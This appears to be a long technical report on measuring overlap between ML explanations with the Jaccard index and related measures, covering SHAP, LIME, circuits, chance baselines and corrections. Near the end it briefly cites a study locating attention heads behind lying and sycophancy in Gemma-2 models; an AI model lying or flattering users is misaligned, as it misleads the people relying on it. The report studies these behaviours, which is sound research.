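# Using Jaccard similarity to compare explanations of the same model

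## Explainers, evidence and the question that overlap is meant to answer

Explanation methods for machine learning take a trained model and something it has done, such as a prediction, and list the parts of the input or the model that mattered most. Two methods run on the same model often return different lists. Researchers measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one of them. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and a score of 0 means they have no items in common. A high score does not necessarily mean that the two methods identified the same evidence.

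In a typical case from credit scoring, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public set of 32,581 consumer loans to predict default, then ranked its 17 input columns with two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. Eight columns appear in both top tens, but only one, the size of the loan as a share of income, appears in both top threes. SHAP ranks it first and LIME ranks it third. LIME's first column records whether the applicant owns their home, and SHAP ranks it eleventh. These rankings are averages over applicants (100 for SHAP, 50 for LIME), so part of the difference may come from the samples rather than the methods.

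Explanations of single decisions can match less well than that. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared explanations of individual transactions, each made of six features. LIME and SHAP shared 41% of their features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that methods can also score the words of the same text very differently.

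Suppose a lender has to tell a rejected applicant why, and SHAP and LIME give different explanations. The two methods may have found the same evidence and ranked it differently, or one of them may be wrong. If the lender had the correct explanation, it could check each method against it and would have no reason to compare the methods with each other. But nobody has the correct explanation for a model complicated enough to need explaining. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that a correct answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is roughly what the explanation was supposed to provide.

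So data scientists use agreement between methods as a substitute for correctness. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that they run several methods and check whether the top features match. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists seven papers that treat high agreement among methods as convergence on a reliable explanation. It also records an objection from Kumar and colleagues (2020) that two methods may share a bias, in which case checking one against the other proves little. Low agreement is also ambiguous. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects in different ways, not because some are worse.

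### What explainers return

An explainer is any method that takes a model, along with a prediction or task, and returns an explanation. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which gives every word or column a score for its contribution to one prediction.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that linear model. The user sets the maximum number of words, K, that can have a score.

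*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the model's expected output. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order. Because the number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, SHAP approximates this average in practice.

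Gradient methods score each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, often multiplied by the feature's value. They fail where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the variable gets no score, although it caused the output's entire rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

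Attribution methods can disagree even on a function of two features. Take min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both features and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns one half to each feature, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added, whichever one that is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prefer Integrated Gradients for other reasons, but they concede that the choice is somewhat subjective in this example.

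Other explainers return a set of features without scores. One such set is a minimal sufficient subset, which preserves the model's decision when all other features are masked, but no longer does so if any feature is removed from it. Minimality matters because the whole input is always sufficient, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) observes. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) find such subsets by masking features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least. Their algorithm then restores features, starting with the last one masked, until the output clears the decision threshold again.

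Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, applied both ideas to a made-up review classifier. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. Their test review calls a film nice and very good. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". Most of the value of "nice" comes from the one-third of orderings in which it is added first and raises the score from 0 to 0.7. Both explanations are accurate, but the minimal sufficient subset leaves out "nice" because "very" and "good" alone produce 0.9.

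Circuits are explanations of how a model works internally. Researchers treat a language model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each word. Its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The basic test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or its average to see how the model's answer changes. Patching instead substitutes the output the component had on a different prompt.

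Several explainers now find circuits automatically. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) ablates each edge in turn and permanently removes it if the model's output barely changes. That takes many runs, so EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP instead learn a mask with an on-off switch for each edge (DiscoGP also has switches for individual weights). Training favours masks that preserve the model's behaviour and penalises every switch left on. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate circuit discovery among the strongest sources of causal evidence about language models, but warn that its results depend on the set-up and on the choice of contrasting prompts.

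### Units, sets and faithfulness

A unit is any item that an explanation can select, such as a column, a word, an attention head or an edge. The universe is the set of all units that an explainer could have selected, and n is its size. In the loan model, n is 17. For text, n depends on the choice of unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that for large language models the meaningful unit may be a piece of a token, a token, a span or a whole document.

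The selected set contains the units identified as evidence in an explanation. Some explainers return this set directly, as a minimal sufficient subset or a circuit. Others return scores, and the researcher applies a cut-off, most often by keeping the k units with the highest scores (the top-k set). Sparsity describes how small the selected set is relative to the universe. For the loan model, a top-3 set is fairly sparse, but a top-10 set is not.

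Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues stress that an explanation can have one without the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ask only for local faithfulness, a match with the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained, because only a full description of the model would be faithful everywhere.

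The usual test of faithfulness removes the selected units and looks for a large change in the output, or keeps only those units and looks for a small one. But scrambling the important pixels of a photograph produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out that the model's score may drop for that reason alone. Faithfulness tests therefore give evidence about an explanation without settling whether it is correct, which is partly why comparing explainers is still attractive.

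### Three meanings of "the same evidence"

When two explanations of a model match, a researcher might draw one of three increasingly strong conclusions. The first is that the explainers selected the same units. The second is that the units in both explanations carry the same information about the input. The third is that both explanations describe the same computation, meaning the same way of turning that information into an output. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

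A toy model with two columns is enough to distinguish them. The columns, x₁ and x₂, each take the value 0, 1 or 2, and the risk score is their product. The applicant has a 1 in both columns, so the score is 1.

Two analysts compute Shapley values for this applicant. One uses a baseline of 0 in both columns, where the score is 0, and finds that each column contributed +0.5. The other uses a baseline of 2 in both, where the score is 4, and finds that each column contributed −1.5. Both select x₁ and x₂, so the units match perfectly, but the two explanations draw different information from them. The first relies on the applicant's values being above 0, which raised the risk, and the second on their being below 2, which lowered it.

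The reverse can also happen. If x₂ were always a copy of x₁, one explainer could select x₁ and another x₂, and their explanations would carry the same information without sharing a unit. The loan data come close to this. Pratama and Tseng describe the loan grade as a function of the interest rate and the applicant's credit history, and SHAP ranks the grade second, the interest rate twelfth and the record of past default sixteenth. An explanation that named the grade and one that named the interest rate and past default would have zero overlap but share much of their content.

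Next, suppose that both analysts use a baseline of 0. Each column now gets +0.5 in both explanations, so the units, the facts and even the weights agree. Yet a model that returned the larger of the two columns, instead of their product, would produce the same weights. The product is above zero only if both columns are, whereas the larger value is above zero if either column is. One analyst could therefore write down "both are needed" and the other "either is enough", and both rules would give the right score of 1 for this applicant, even though only the first is true of the model.

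Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use pairs of decisions to argue against importance weights. In one pair, the first decision requires two features together and the second requires only one of them, either one, yet SHAP gives both features a weight of 0.5 in each case. Someone who wants to reverse the first decision can change either feature, but reversing the second requires changing both.

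Minimal sufficient subsets do distinguish these two rules. The "both" rule has one subset containing both columns, and the "either" rule has two subsets with one column each. So some explainers reveal more about the computation than others. But Carter, Mueller and colleagues caution that their subsets identify the information a model uses and do not summarise the operations inside it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan require that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions, however differently the networks are built. This requirement is sensible for deciding which inputs mattered, but attributions that satisfy it can't distinguish between internal mechanisms that produce identical behavior. Circuits are meant to fill this gap, but a circuit reduced to a list of heads and edges has the same weakness as a list of input columns, because it omits what the heads compute.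 Decoding information from a head isn't enough either, because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note, the model may never use that information.

The Jaccard index measures only how much two sets of selected units overlap. It doesn't account for the signs, weights, baselines or rules behind those selections. In the toy model, the two explanations with opposite signs therefore get a perfect score of 1, and so do the rules "both are needed" and "either is enough".

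## The Jaccard index and the measures close to it

For two selected sets A and B, the Jaccard index is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|),

where the bars stand for the number of units in a set. The second form needs only the two set sizes and the number of shared units. Units that neither explainer selected don't appear in it, so J itself doesn't depend on the size of the universe, although the J to expect from chance does. If both sets are empty, J is 0/0 and has no value.

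The botanist Paul Jaccard introduced the index in 1901 to compare the plants of different alpine regions. Honegger (2018) applied it early on to explanations in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, using sets of cases rather than features. Honegger trained models to predict which of four machine components would fail, if any, explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP, and sorted the explanations into five clusters. If similar cases get similar explanations, each cluster should correspond to one predicted class, and Honegger used J to measure how closely the clusters matched the classes. For a neural network's predictions that component 1 would fail, one clustering method gave a J of 0.74 with LIME and 0.97 with SHAP.

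Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, used J to compare the top-k words from different explainers for the same model. They chose it because people usually see only the top few features, and because some explainers give most words a score of zero. Their paper prints top-ten lists for one restaurant review. For a recurrent network, LIME and the network's own attention weights share five words ("ingredients", "fresh", "quick", "favorite" and "always"), so J is 5/15, or 0.33. For the language model BERT, the two lists share only the word "enough", so J is 1/19, or 0.05.

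### Turning scores into sets

J compares sets, but most explainers return scores. In the following made-up example, two explainers, A and B, score ten columns of a loan application. A positive score means that the column raised the predicted risk of default. The absolute values of each explainer's scores add up to 100.

| Column | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | +30 | +17 |
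| Income | −20 | +24 |
| Past default | +15 | +9 |
| Interest rate | +10 | +7 |
| Housing | +8 | +20 |
| Savings | −6 | −12 |
| Age | +5 | +3 |
| Years in job | −3 | −5 |
| Loan purpose | +2 | +1 |
| Credit cards | +1 | +2 |

The first comparison uses the top-k sets, with k = 4 and signs ignored. A's set contains loan size, income, past default and interest rate. B's contains income, housing, loan size and savings. The sets share two of the six columns in their union, so J is 0.33.

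The explanations give no reason to choose k = 4, and J is sensitive to k. For k = 1 to 6, J is 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and at k = 7 it drops to 0.75. Petković, Škrlj and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzzy Jaccard Index*, found the same instability in a pair of lists where each item has swapped places with its neighbour, with J equal to 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2 and 0.5 at k = 3. A small k is not necessarily safer. Lai and colleagues expected different approaches to agree more on the most important features, but found that they were no more alike even on the single top word.

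A fixed threshold keeps every unit whose score reaches a set value. Honegger mentions dropping features with an impact below 5%. In the loan example, this leaves seven columns for each explainer, and J rises to 0.75. The rule assumes that both explainers score on the same scale, which they often don't. It can also leave an explainer with no columns if its scores are spread thinly across many columns.

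Another approach keeps the smallest set that holds a given share of the total attribution. To reach half the total, A needs loan size and income (30 + 20), while B needs income, housing and loan size (24 + 20 + 17). J is now 0.67, the highest score possible for sets of two and three units. The researcher also has to decide whether positive and negative scores cancel in the total. If they do, A's total falls to 42 and B's to 66. If the researcher then adds columns from the highest score down, A reaches half its total with loan size alone and B with income and housing, so J is 0.

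Explainers that learn a binary mask, such as the circuit methods described earlier, still depend on these choices during training, even though they return a set directly. A stronger penalty on open switches produces a smaller set. The switches also usually take values between 0 and 1 during training, so someone has to decide where to round them. Two masks for the same model may therefore differ because of their settings.

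The signs of the scores also affect which features enter a top-k set. Lai and colleagues rank features by absolute score, so a strong reason against the prediction counts as much as a strong reason for it. A lender explaining a rejection might want only the columns that raised the risk. If we take the four highest signed scores instead, A's set is loan size, past default, interest rate and housing, and B's is income, housing, loan size and past default. J rises from 0.33 to 0.6.

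Ties and zeros cause a less visible problem. Suppose B scored only three columns, as LIME does when the user caps the number of features. B's top three would be the same as before, but the other seven columns would tie for fourth place at zero. If the software picks past default or interest rate for fourth place, J is 0.6. If it picks any of the other five, J is 0.33, and if the researcher leaves B with three columns, J is 0.4. When both explainers have spare places and the software fills them in column order, the two sets can match on columns that neither explainer gave any weight.

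### Seven measures on one pair of explanations

The table below gives J and six related measures for the loan example. The first four measures use the top-four sets, selected by absolute score. The last three use the absolute scores of all ten columns.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Shared columns / columns in either set = 2/6 | 0.33 |
| Dice coefficient | Twice the shared columns / sum of the set sizes = 4/8 | 0.50 |
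| Feature agreement | Shared columns / k = 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | Shared columns with the same sign / k = 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Weighted Jaccard | Sum of the smaller scores / sum of the larger scores = 75/125 | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 0.82 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.5) | Weighted average of the agreement at each depth | 0.29 |

J, Dice and feature agreement contain the same information when the sets are of equal size. If each set has k units and they share m, feature agreement (FA) is m/k, and Dice is 2m/2k, which is the same number. The union contains 2k − m units, so J = m/(2k − m). Dividing the top and bottom by k gives

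J = FA / (2 − FA).

A feature agreement of 0.5 is therefore a J of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. J is lower than feature agreement except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. In the loan rankings at the start of this report, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten columns, which is a feature agreement of 0.8 but a J of 0.67. A J of 0.67 in one paper and a feature agreement of 0.8 in another may therefore represent the same overlap.

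Feature agreement and sign agreement come from Krishna and colleagues. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for both, and for a stricter measure called rank agreement, which counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both explanations. Rank agreement is 0 in the loan example, because loan size is first for A and third for B, and income is second for A and first for B. Sign agreement is easy to misread because it divides by k rather than by the number of shared features, so it can never exceed feature agreement. The explainers share two columns and agree on the sign of one of them, loan size, which is half of the signs they have in common, but the score is 0.25 because k is 4.

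Weighted Jaccard adds up scores instead of counting columns. For each column, it adds the smaller of the two scores to the numerator and the larger to the denominator. Housing, for example, adds 8 to the numerator and 20 to the denominator, so it counts as partial overlap even though it just missed A's top four. If every score is 0 or 1, the result is ordinary J. *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) proposes this measure for interpreting explanations of models that choose treatments for pancreatic cancer.

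Weighted Jaccard depends on how researchers prepare the scores. If B reported the same explanation with every score doubled, the result would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, so researchers should put both explainers on a common scale first. The formula also requires nonnegative scores. Taking absolute values meets this requirement but treats A's −20 for income and B's +24 as near agreement. Giving each column separate positive and negative entries instead lowers the result to 55/145, or 0.38. Much of the 0.60 comes from scores outside each explainer's top four columns. Setting those scores to zero reduces it to 37/111, or 0.33, which happens to equal J.

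Spearman correlation compares complete rankings. Without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a column's two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, so its values aren't on the same scale as J. The squared differences in the example add up to 30, which gives 1 − 180/990, or 0.82. The correlation is high because no column moves by more than three places and the last four barely move. Swapping the ninth and tenth columns lowers the correlation as much as swapping the first and second, though few users of an explanation would consider the two swaps equally important.

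Spearman correlation can also miss differences in sign when features are ranked by absolute score. Schwarzschild and colleagues rank them this way, and they show a pair of explanations whose Spearman correlation is 1.00 but whose Pearson correlation, computed from the signed scores, is −0.83.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Webber and colleagues proposed it in 2010, according to *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025), and researchers often use it to compare search engines. The agreement at depth d is the number of items shared by the two top-d lists, divided by d. Rank-biased overlap combines the agreement at every depth:

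RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (agreement at depth d).

*Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) describes p as the probability of continuing to the next rank. With p = 0.5, half the weight falls on the first rank, where A has loan size and B has income, so the score can't be much above 0.5 whatever happens further down. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) uses p = 0.85 and stops the sum at the end of the list. For ten columns, identical rankings would then score only 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80. The loan example scores 0.48, which becomes 0.60 after division by that maximum. (The same correction makes no visible difference at p = 0.5.)

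Ties also affect this measure. Researchers have often broken them at random or by an arbitrary rule such as document number, but *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that handling them properly can change the scores substantially.

Petković and colleagues' fuzzy Jaccard index is a compromise between J and weighted Jaccard. It gives the top k features full membership and every other feature partial membership, equal to its score divided by the k-th highest score. Housing's score from A is 8 and A's fourth-highest score is 10, so housing's membership in A's set is 0.8. Across the six columns in either top four, the smaller memberships add up to 4.73 and the larger ones to 6, so the index is 4.73/6, or 0.79. A and B largely agree on this measure because the columns in only one top four narrowly miss the other.

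These measures capture different things, so there is no reason to expect their scores to match. Sign agreement, the lowest score in the table, is the most relevant to a lender who must give an applicant four reasons and say which way each one counted. The score of 0.82 is the relevant one for an analyst who wants to know whether two explainers order the columns similarly overall.

### Changes that leave J the same

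Reversing the order of A's top four leaves J at 0.33. Petković and colleagues also compare a ranking of n items with two others. One swaps the top and bottom halves of the list but keeps the order within each half. The other reverses the whole list. Both give the same J at every k, even though the first preserves many of the original relations between items and the second preserves none.

The scores affect J only by determining which columns are selected. A could give loan size a score of 90 and the other three selected columns almost nothing, and J wouldn't change as long as those four still ranked highest. A's set includes interest rate, which scored 10, but excludes housing, which scored 8, even though that difference could easily be noise.

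J also doesn't account for interactions between columns. If the researcher selects columns by absolute value, it doesn't account for the signs of the scores either. The toy model above has an example of each.

In text, a word's position can be lost before J is computed. Lai and colleagues, for example, average a recurrent network's attention over all occurrences of a word. Suppose a review contains "good" twice, once in "good food" and once in "not good". If one explainer selects only the first occurrence and the other only the second, J is 1 when the units are distinct words and 0 when they are positions in the text. J also counts only exact matches, so there is no overlap if one explainer selects "not" and the other selects the "good" beside it.

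### From one input to many

Researchers rarely report J for a single prediction. Lai and colleagues compute it for each text and average the results. Another option is to compute a single J after pooling the inputs, either by combining the selected sets from all inputs or by averaging the scores and taking one top-k set per explainer.

Averaging and pooling can give opposite results. Suppose that for one applicant explainer A selects income and savings while explainer B selects age and housing, and that for another applicant they do the reverse. The explainers share no columns for either applicant, so J is 0 for each and the average is 0. But across the two applicants both explainers select the same four columns, so the pooled J is 1.

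Pooling can also lower the score. Suppose both explainers select only income for nine applicants out of ten, and for the last one A selects age and B selects savings. The average J is 0.9. The pooled sets are {income, age} and {income, savings}, and their J is only 0.33 because a feature selected for one applicant counts as much as a feature selected for nine. The average is the better guide for someone who has to explain individual decisions. Pooled sets are more useful for questions about the whole model, such as which columns a bank should audit.

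The conversion between J and feature agreement also doesn't work for averages. If two inputs have feature agreements of 1 and 0, their J values are also 1 and 0, so both measures average 0.5. Applying the formula to the average feature agreement would instead give a J of 0.33. When feature agreement varies between inputs, the average J is always higher than the formula's result, so a reader can't calculate it from a published average of feature agreement.

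A study of university courses shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a separate neural network for each of nine courses to predict whether students would pass, using 110 features of their online behaviour. They explained the predictions for 100 students per course with LIME and SHAP, then averaged the scores over weeks and students to get one feature ranking per explainer and course. They compared these rankings by J on the top ten features, reasoning that a teacher could act on only a few, and by Spearman correlation on all 110.

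The two measures gave different results for how consistent each explainer was across courses. By J, each explainer's top ten in one course resembled its top ten in others, although SHAP's results varied a lot. By Spearman, LIME's results were not significantly correlated across courses, and SHAP's were significantly correlated only among four courses. Those four covered two subjects, each taught both fully online and in a format that combined online preparation with class time. Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of measure is essential, and Swamy (2025) repeats the study and the conclusion in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*.

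Neither measure showed strong agreement between LIME and SHAP on the same model, though. The measures' different results on consistency may also have a technical cause. The researchers left LIME at its default limit of ten features per explanation, so most of the 110 features had a score of zero in any one explanation. Those zeros mostly don't affect a top-ten comparison, but a correlation over all 110 features includes many rankings based on very little evidence. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using ranks instead of sets from the effect of comparing 110 features instead of ten.

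## How much overlap to expect from chance and from noise

A J of 0.43 can be the lowest score two explanations could get, or it can be more than a hundred times what chance would give. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know the chance overlap, the score to expect from sets picked at random. It also helps to know the self-overlap, the score between two runs of the same explainer.

### Overlap by chance

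Suppose explainer A picks a units at random from a universe of n, and explainer B picks b. Each of B's units has a probability of a/n of being in A's set too, so the sets share ab/n units on average. The number they share follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back:

P(m shared) = C(a, m) × C(n − a, b − m) / C(n, b).

Here C(a, m) is the number of ways to choose m units from a. If a + b is greater than n, the two sets must share at least a + b − n units, because there are only n units in total.

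Replacing the number of shared units in the formula for J with its average gives

expected J ≈ (ab/n) / (a + b − ab/n),

which simplifies to k/(2n − k) when both sets have k units. The true value is slightly higher, because each extra shared unit raises J by more than the last one did.

For a model with seven features, explanation B has 21 possible top-five sets. Whatever explanation A's set is, ten of these share three features with it, ten share four, and one is identical. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.60, and it averages 0.71 by chance. J can be 0.43, 0.67 or 1, and it averages 0.57 by chance.

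The graph of GPT-2 small, a language model, has 32,491 edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges each share 1.2 edges on average, and about 29% of pairs share none, so the expected J is 0.003. If 200-edge circuits from two explainers share 120 edges, J is 120/280, or 0.43. This is the lowest possible score in the seven-feature example, but here it is overwhelming evidence that the overlap is not due to chance.

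Both extremes occur in practice. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), random sets score between 0.75 and 0.77 in one comparison and 0.005 in another. (Random sets of equal size reach 0.75 only if each contains about 86% of the universe.)

The loan rankings at the start of this report fall in between. Two random top tens from the 17 columns would share 5.9 columns on average, and at least eight, as SHAP's and LIME's did, about 5% of the time. Sharing one column in the top three is even less impressive, since 46% of random pairs of top threes share at least one.

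Statisticians disagree about the right model of chance. In *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) argue that the hypergeometric distribution is the only correct one once the set sizes are fixed. In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) found that this distribution can give inaccurate p-values. In their model, each unit enters each set independently with some probability, so the set sizes vary. If that probability is k/n for both sets, the expected J is exactly k/(2n − k).

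The choice of model should depend on how the researcher forms the sets. With top-k sets, the researcher fixes the sizes in advance, so the hypergeometric distribution fits. With a threshold or a learned mask, the sizes change from run to run, and Chung and colleagues' model may fit better.

### Correcting for chance

The table applies four corrections to the three pairs above.

| Shared units | J | Expected J | Lift | Adjusted J | Kuncheva's index | Affinity (α) |
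|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, from 7 features | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.75 | −0.33 | −0.40 | −∞ |
| 8 of 10, from 17 columns | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 2.1 |
| 120 of 200, from 32,491 edges | 0.43 | 0.003 | about 140 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 6.4 |

Lift is the observed J divided by the expected J, so 1 is the chance level. Sparse autoencoders re-express a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers often have one language model describe each feature and another score the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used lift to check whether the ten best-scoring features stayed the same when they changed the scoring process. When they drew new example texts from the same source, the lift was near or below 1 for three of the four scoring metrics. When they reworded the descriptions, it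 reached about 44.

They suggest a lift of 2 as a pass mark. With about 250 features, as in their experiments, the chance J for top tens is 0.02, so the pass mark is a J of 0.04. Two top tens that share a single feature have a J of 0.05 and would pass, although nine features in each are different. Lift is therefore useful for detecting overlap beyond chance, but the overlap can be small even when the lift is large. About a third of random pairs share at least one feature, so an average over many pairs is safer evidence than one pair. In the seven-feature example, even identical sets would fail, because their lift is only 1.8.

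Adjusted J puts chance at 0 and identical sets at 1:

adjusted J = (J − expected J) / (1 − expected J).

Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, used this correction to grade multiple-choice answers about regional vocabulary, because the number of options varied from two to twenty. Country scores correlated significantly with a chance baseline for eight of ten language models before the correction, and for only three afterwards. Kawasaki also set negative scores to zero. When comparing explainers, it is better to keep negative scores, because random sets would otherwise average above zero.

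Kuncheva's index applies the same idea to the number of shared units, m, for two sets of size k:

Kuncheva's index = (m − k²/n) / (k − k²/n).

Kuncheva's index counts shared units, so it is closer to feature agreement than to J. This is why the circuits score 0.60 on it and 0.43 on adjusted J. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024) want such measures to have a constant value for random sets, and limits that don't depend on k or n (*An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*). Kuncheva's index has a constant value for random sets and its maximum is always 1, but its minimum varies with k and n. The minimum is −0.40 for the seven features and −0.006 for the circuits.

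Mainali and colleagues propose a different kind of correction, called affinity. Let p₁ be the probability that B selects a unit that A selected, and p₂ the probability that B selects a unit that A didn't. Then

α = log [ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂)) ].

An α of 0 means that B is equally likely to select a unit whether or not A selected it. If α is positive, B is more likely to select the units that A selected, and if it is negative, B is less likely to. For the loan rankings α is 2.1, so the odds that LIME selects a column are about eight times as high if SHAP selected it as if SHAP did not.

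Their main argument is that the same J can reflect either a positive or a negative association. In a universe of 100 units, two sets of 80 that share 60 have a J of 0.6, but they would share 64 on average by chance, and 60 is the fewest they could share. Two sets of 20 that share 15 also have a J of 0.6, but they would share only four on average by chance.

Chance overlap can reverse a study's conclusion. Mainali and colleagues reanalysed data on the plants of 16 Italian islands before and after 1950. The original analysis used J and found that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands, which contradicted ecological theory. The result reversed when they used α instead. J is higher for common species even when they occur independently, and it is likewise higher for explainers that select many units.

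They also reject the common remedy of subtracting the expected J and dividing by its standard deviation. The distribution of J is often skewed, so scores of 2 and −2 don't represent equally strong associations.

Affinity has drawbacks too. It is infinite for identical sets and for sets with the least possible overlap, like the five-feature sets in the table. It also measures association rather than shared content. The circuits have a very high α of 6.4, yet 80 of the 200 edges in each are missing from the other. None of these corrections replaces J, so it makes sense to report J, the set sizes and n along with whichever correction a researcher prefers.

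### Why random sets are too easy to beat

All four corrections usually assume that every unit is equally likely to be selected, but real explainers select some units more often than others. Almost any explainer is more likely to select a frequent word, a striking patch of an image or an edge that carries a lot of information on every prompt. Two explainers that tend to select the same kinds of units will overlap more than random sets would, even if neither has found anything specific to the prediction.

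*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 language models, EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks had a J between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for working out which person in a sentence receives something were identical. If two explainers had a J of 0.7 on one of these tasks, they might just have found components that Gemma-2 uses across tasks. Individual neurons overlapped much less, with a J of at most 0.19 except between two closely related tasks.

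A better baseline uses random sets that keep the real sets' preference for certain parts of the model, such as particular layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads involved in lying with those involved in sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. In a Gemma-2 model with 208 heads, the two top-15 sets share 13 heads, while sets drawn at random from the whole model would share about one. But the important heads for both behaviours might be in the same layers. If they all came from the same four layers of eight heads, for example, random sets drawn from those layers would share about seven.

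The researchers therefore shuffled the labels of the heads within each layer, which kept the number of selected heads in every layer the same. In all eight models they tested this way, the observed overlap was significant at p < 0.0001, the lowest value 10,000 shuffles could give.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studied the heads that determine whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory when the two conflict. It compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that the two versions shared seven to nine of their top ten heads. Its test is called a "permutation null", but it is the hypergeometric calculation over all heads, without any matching.

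Between 81% and 100% of the shared heads were in the upper half of the network, so random draws from that half would be a fairer comparison. Their conclusion would still hold, since halving the pool of heads only doubles the expected number of shared heads, to less than one. They did match layers in a separate test of causal effect, where ablating five selected heads that favour the prompt changed the models' behaviour more than ablating any of ten random sets of five from the same layers.

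Researchers can also weight the random draws by the units' scores, as *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* does for groups of edges. Weighting alone won't fix the problem of tied scores, though. In the same paper, many attention heads had the same score, and the overlap between top-ten sets was high when a fixed rule broke the ties but fell sharply when they were broken at random.

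In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) tested whether a less resource-intensive type of sparse autoencoder learns features that a standard one lacks. A feature counted as novel if J between the set of tokens on which it was active and that of its best match in the standard autoencoder was below 0.1. Rare features have small sets, which seldom overlap much with anything, so many would count as novel by default. Mendoza-Smith therefore drew 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each the same size as the feature's own set.

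In the most compressed version, 85% of the real features were novel, compared with 97% of the random sets. The real features overlapped with standard ones more than expected from their rarity. However, the random sets were matched to the real features only in size, which doesn't account for some tokens activating many features.

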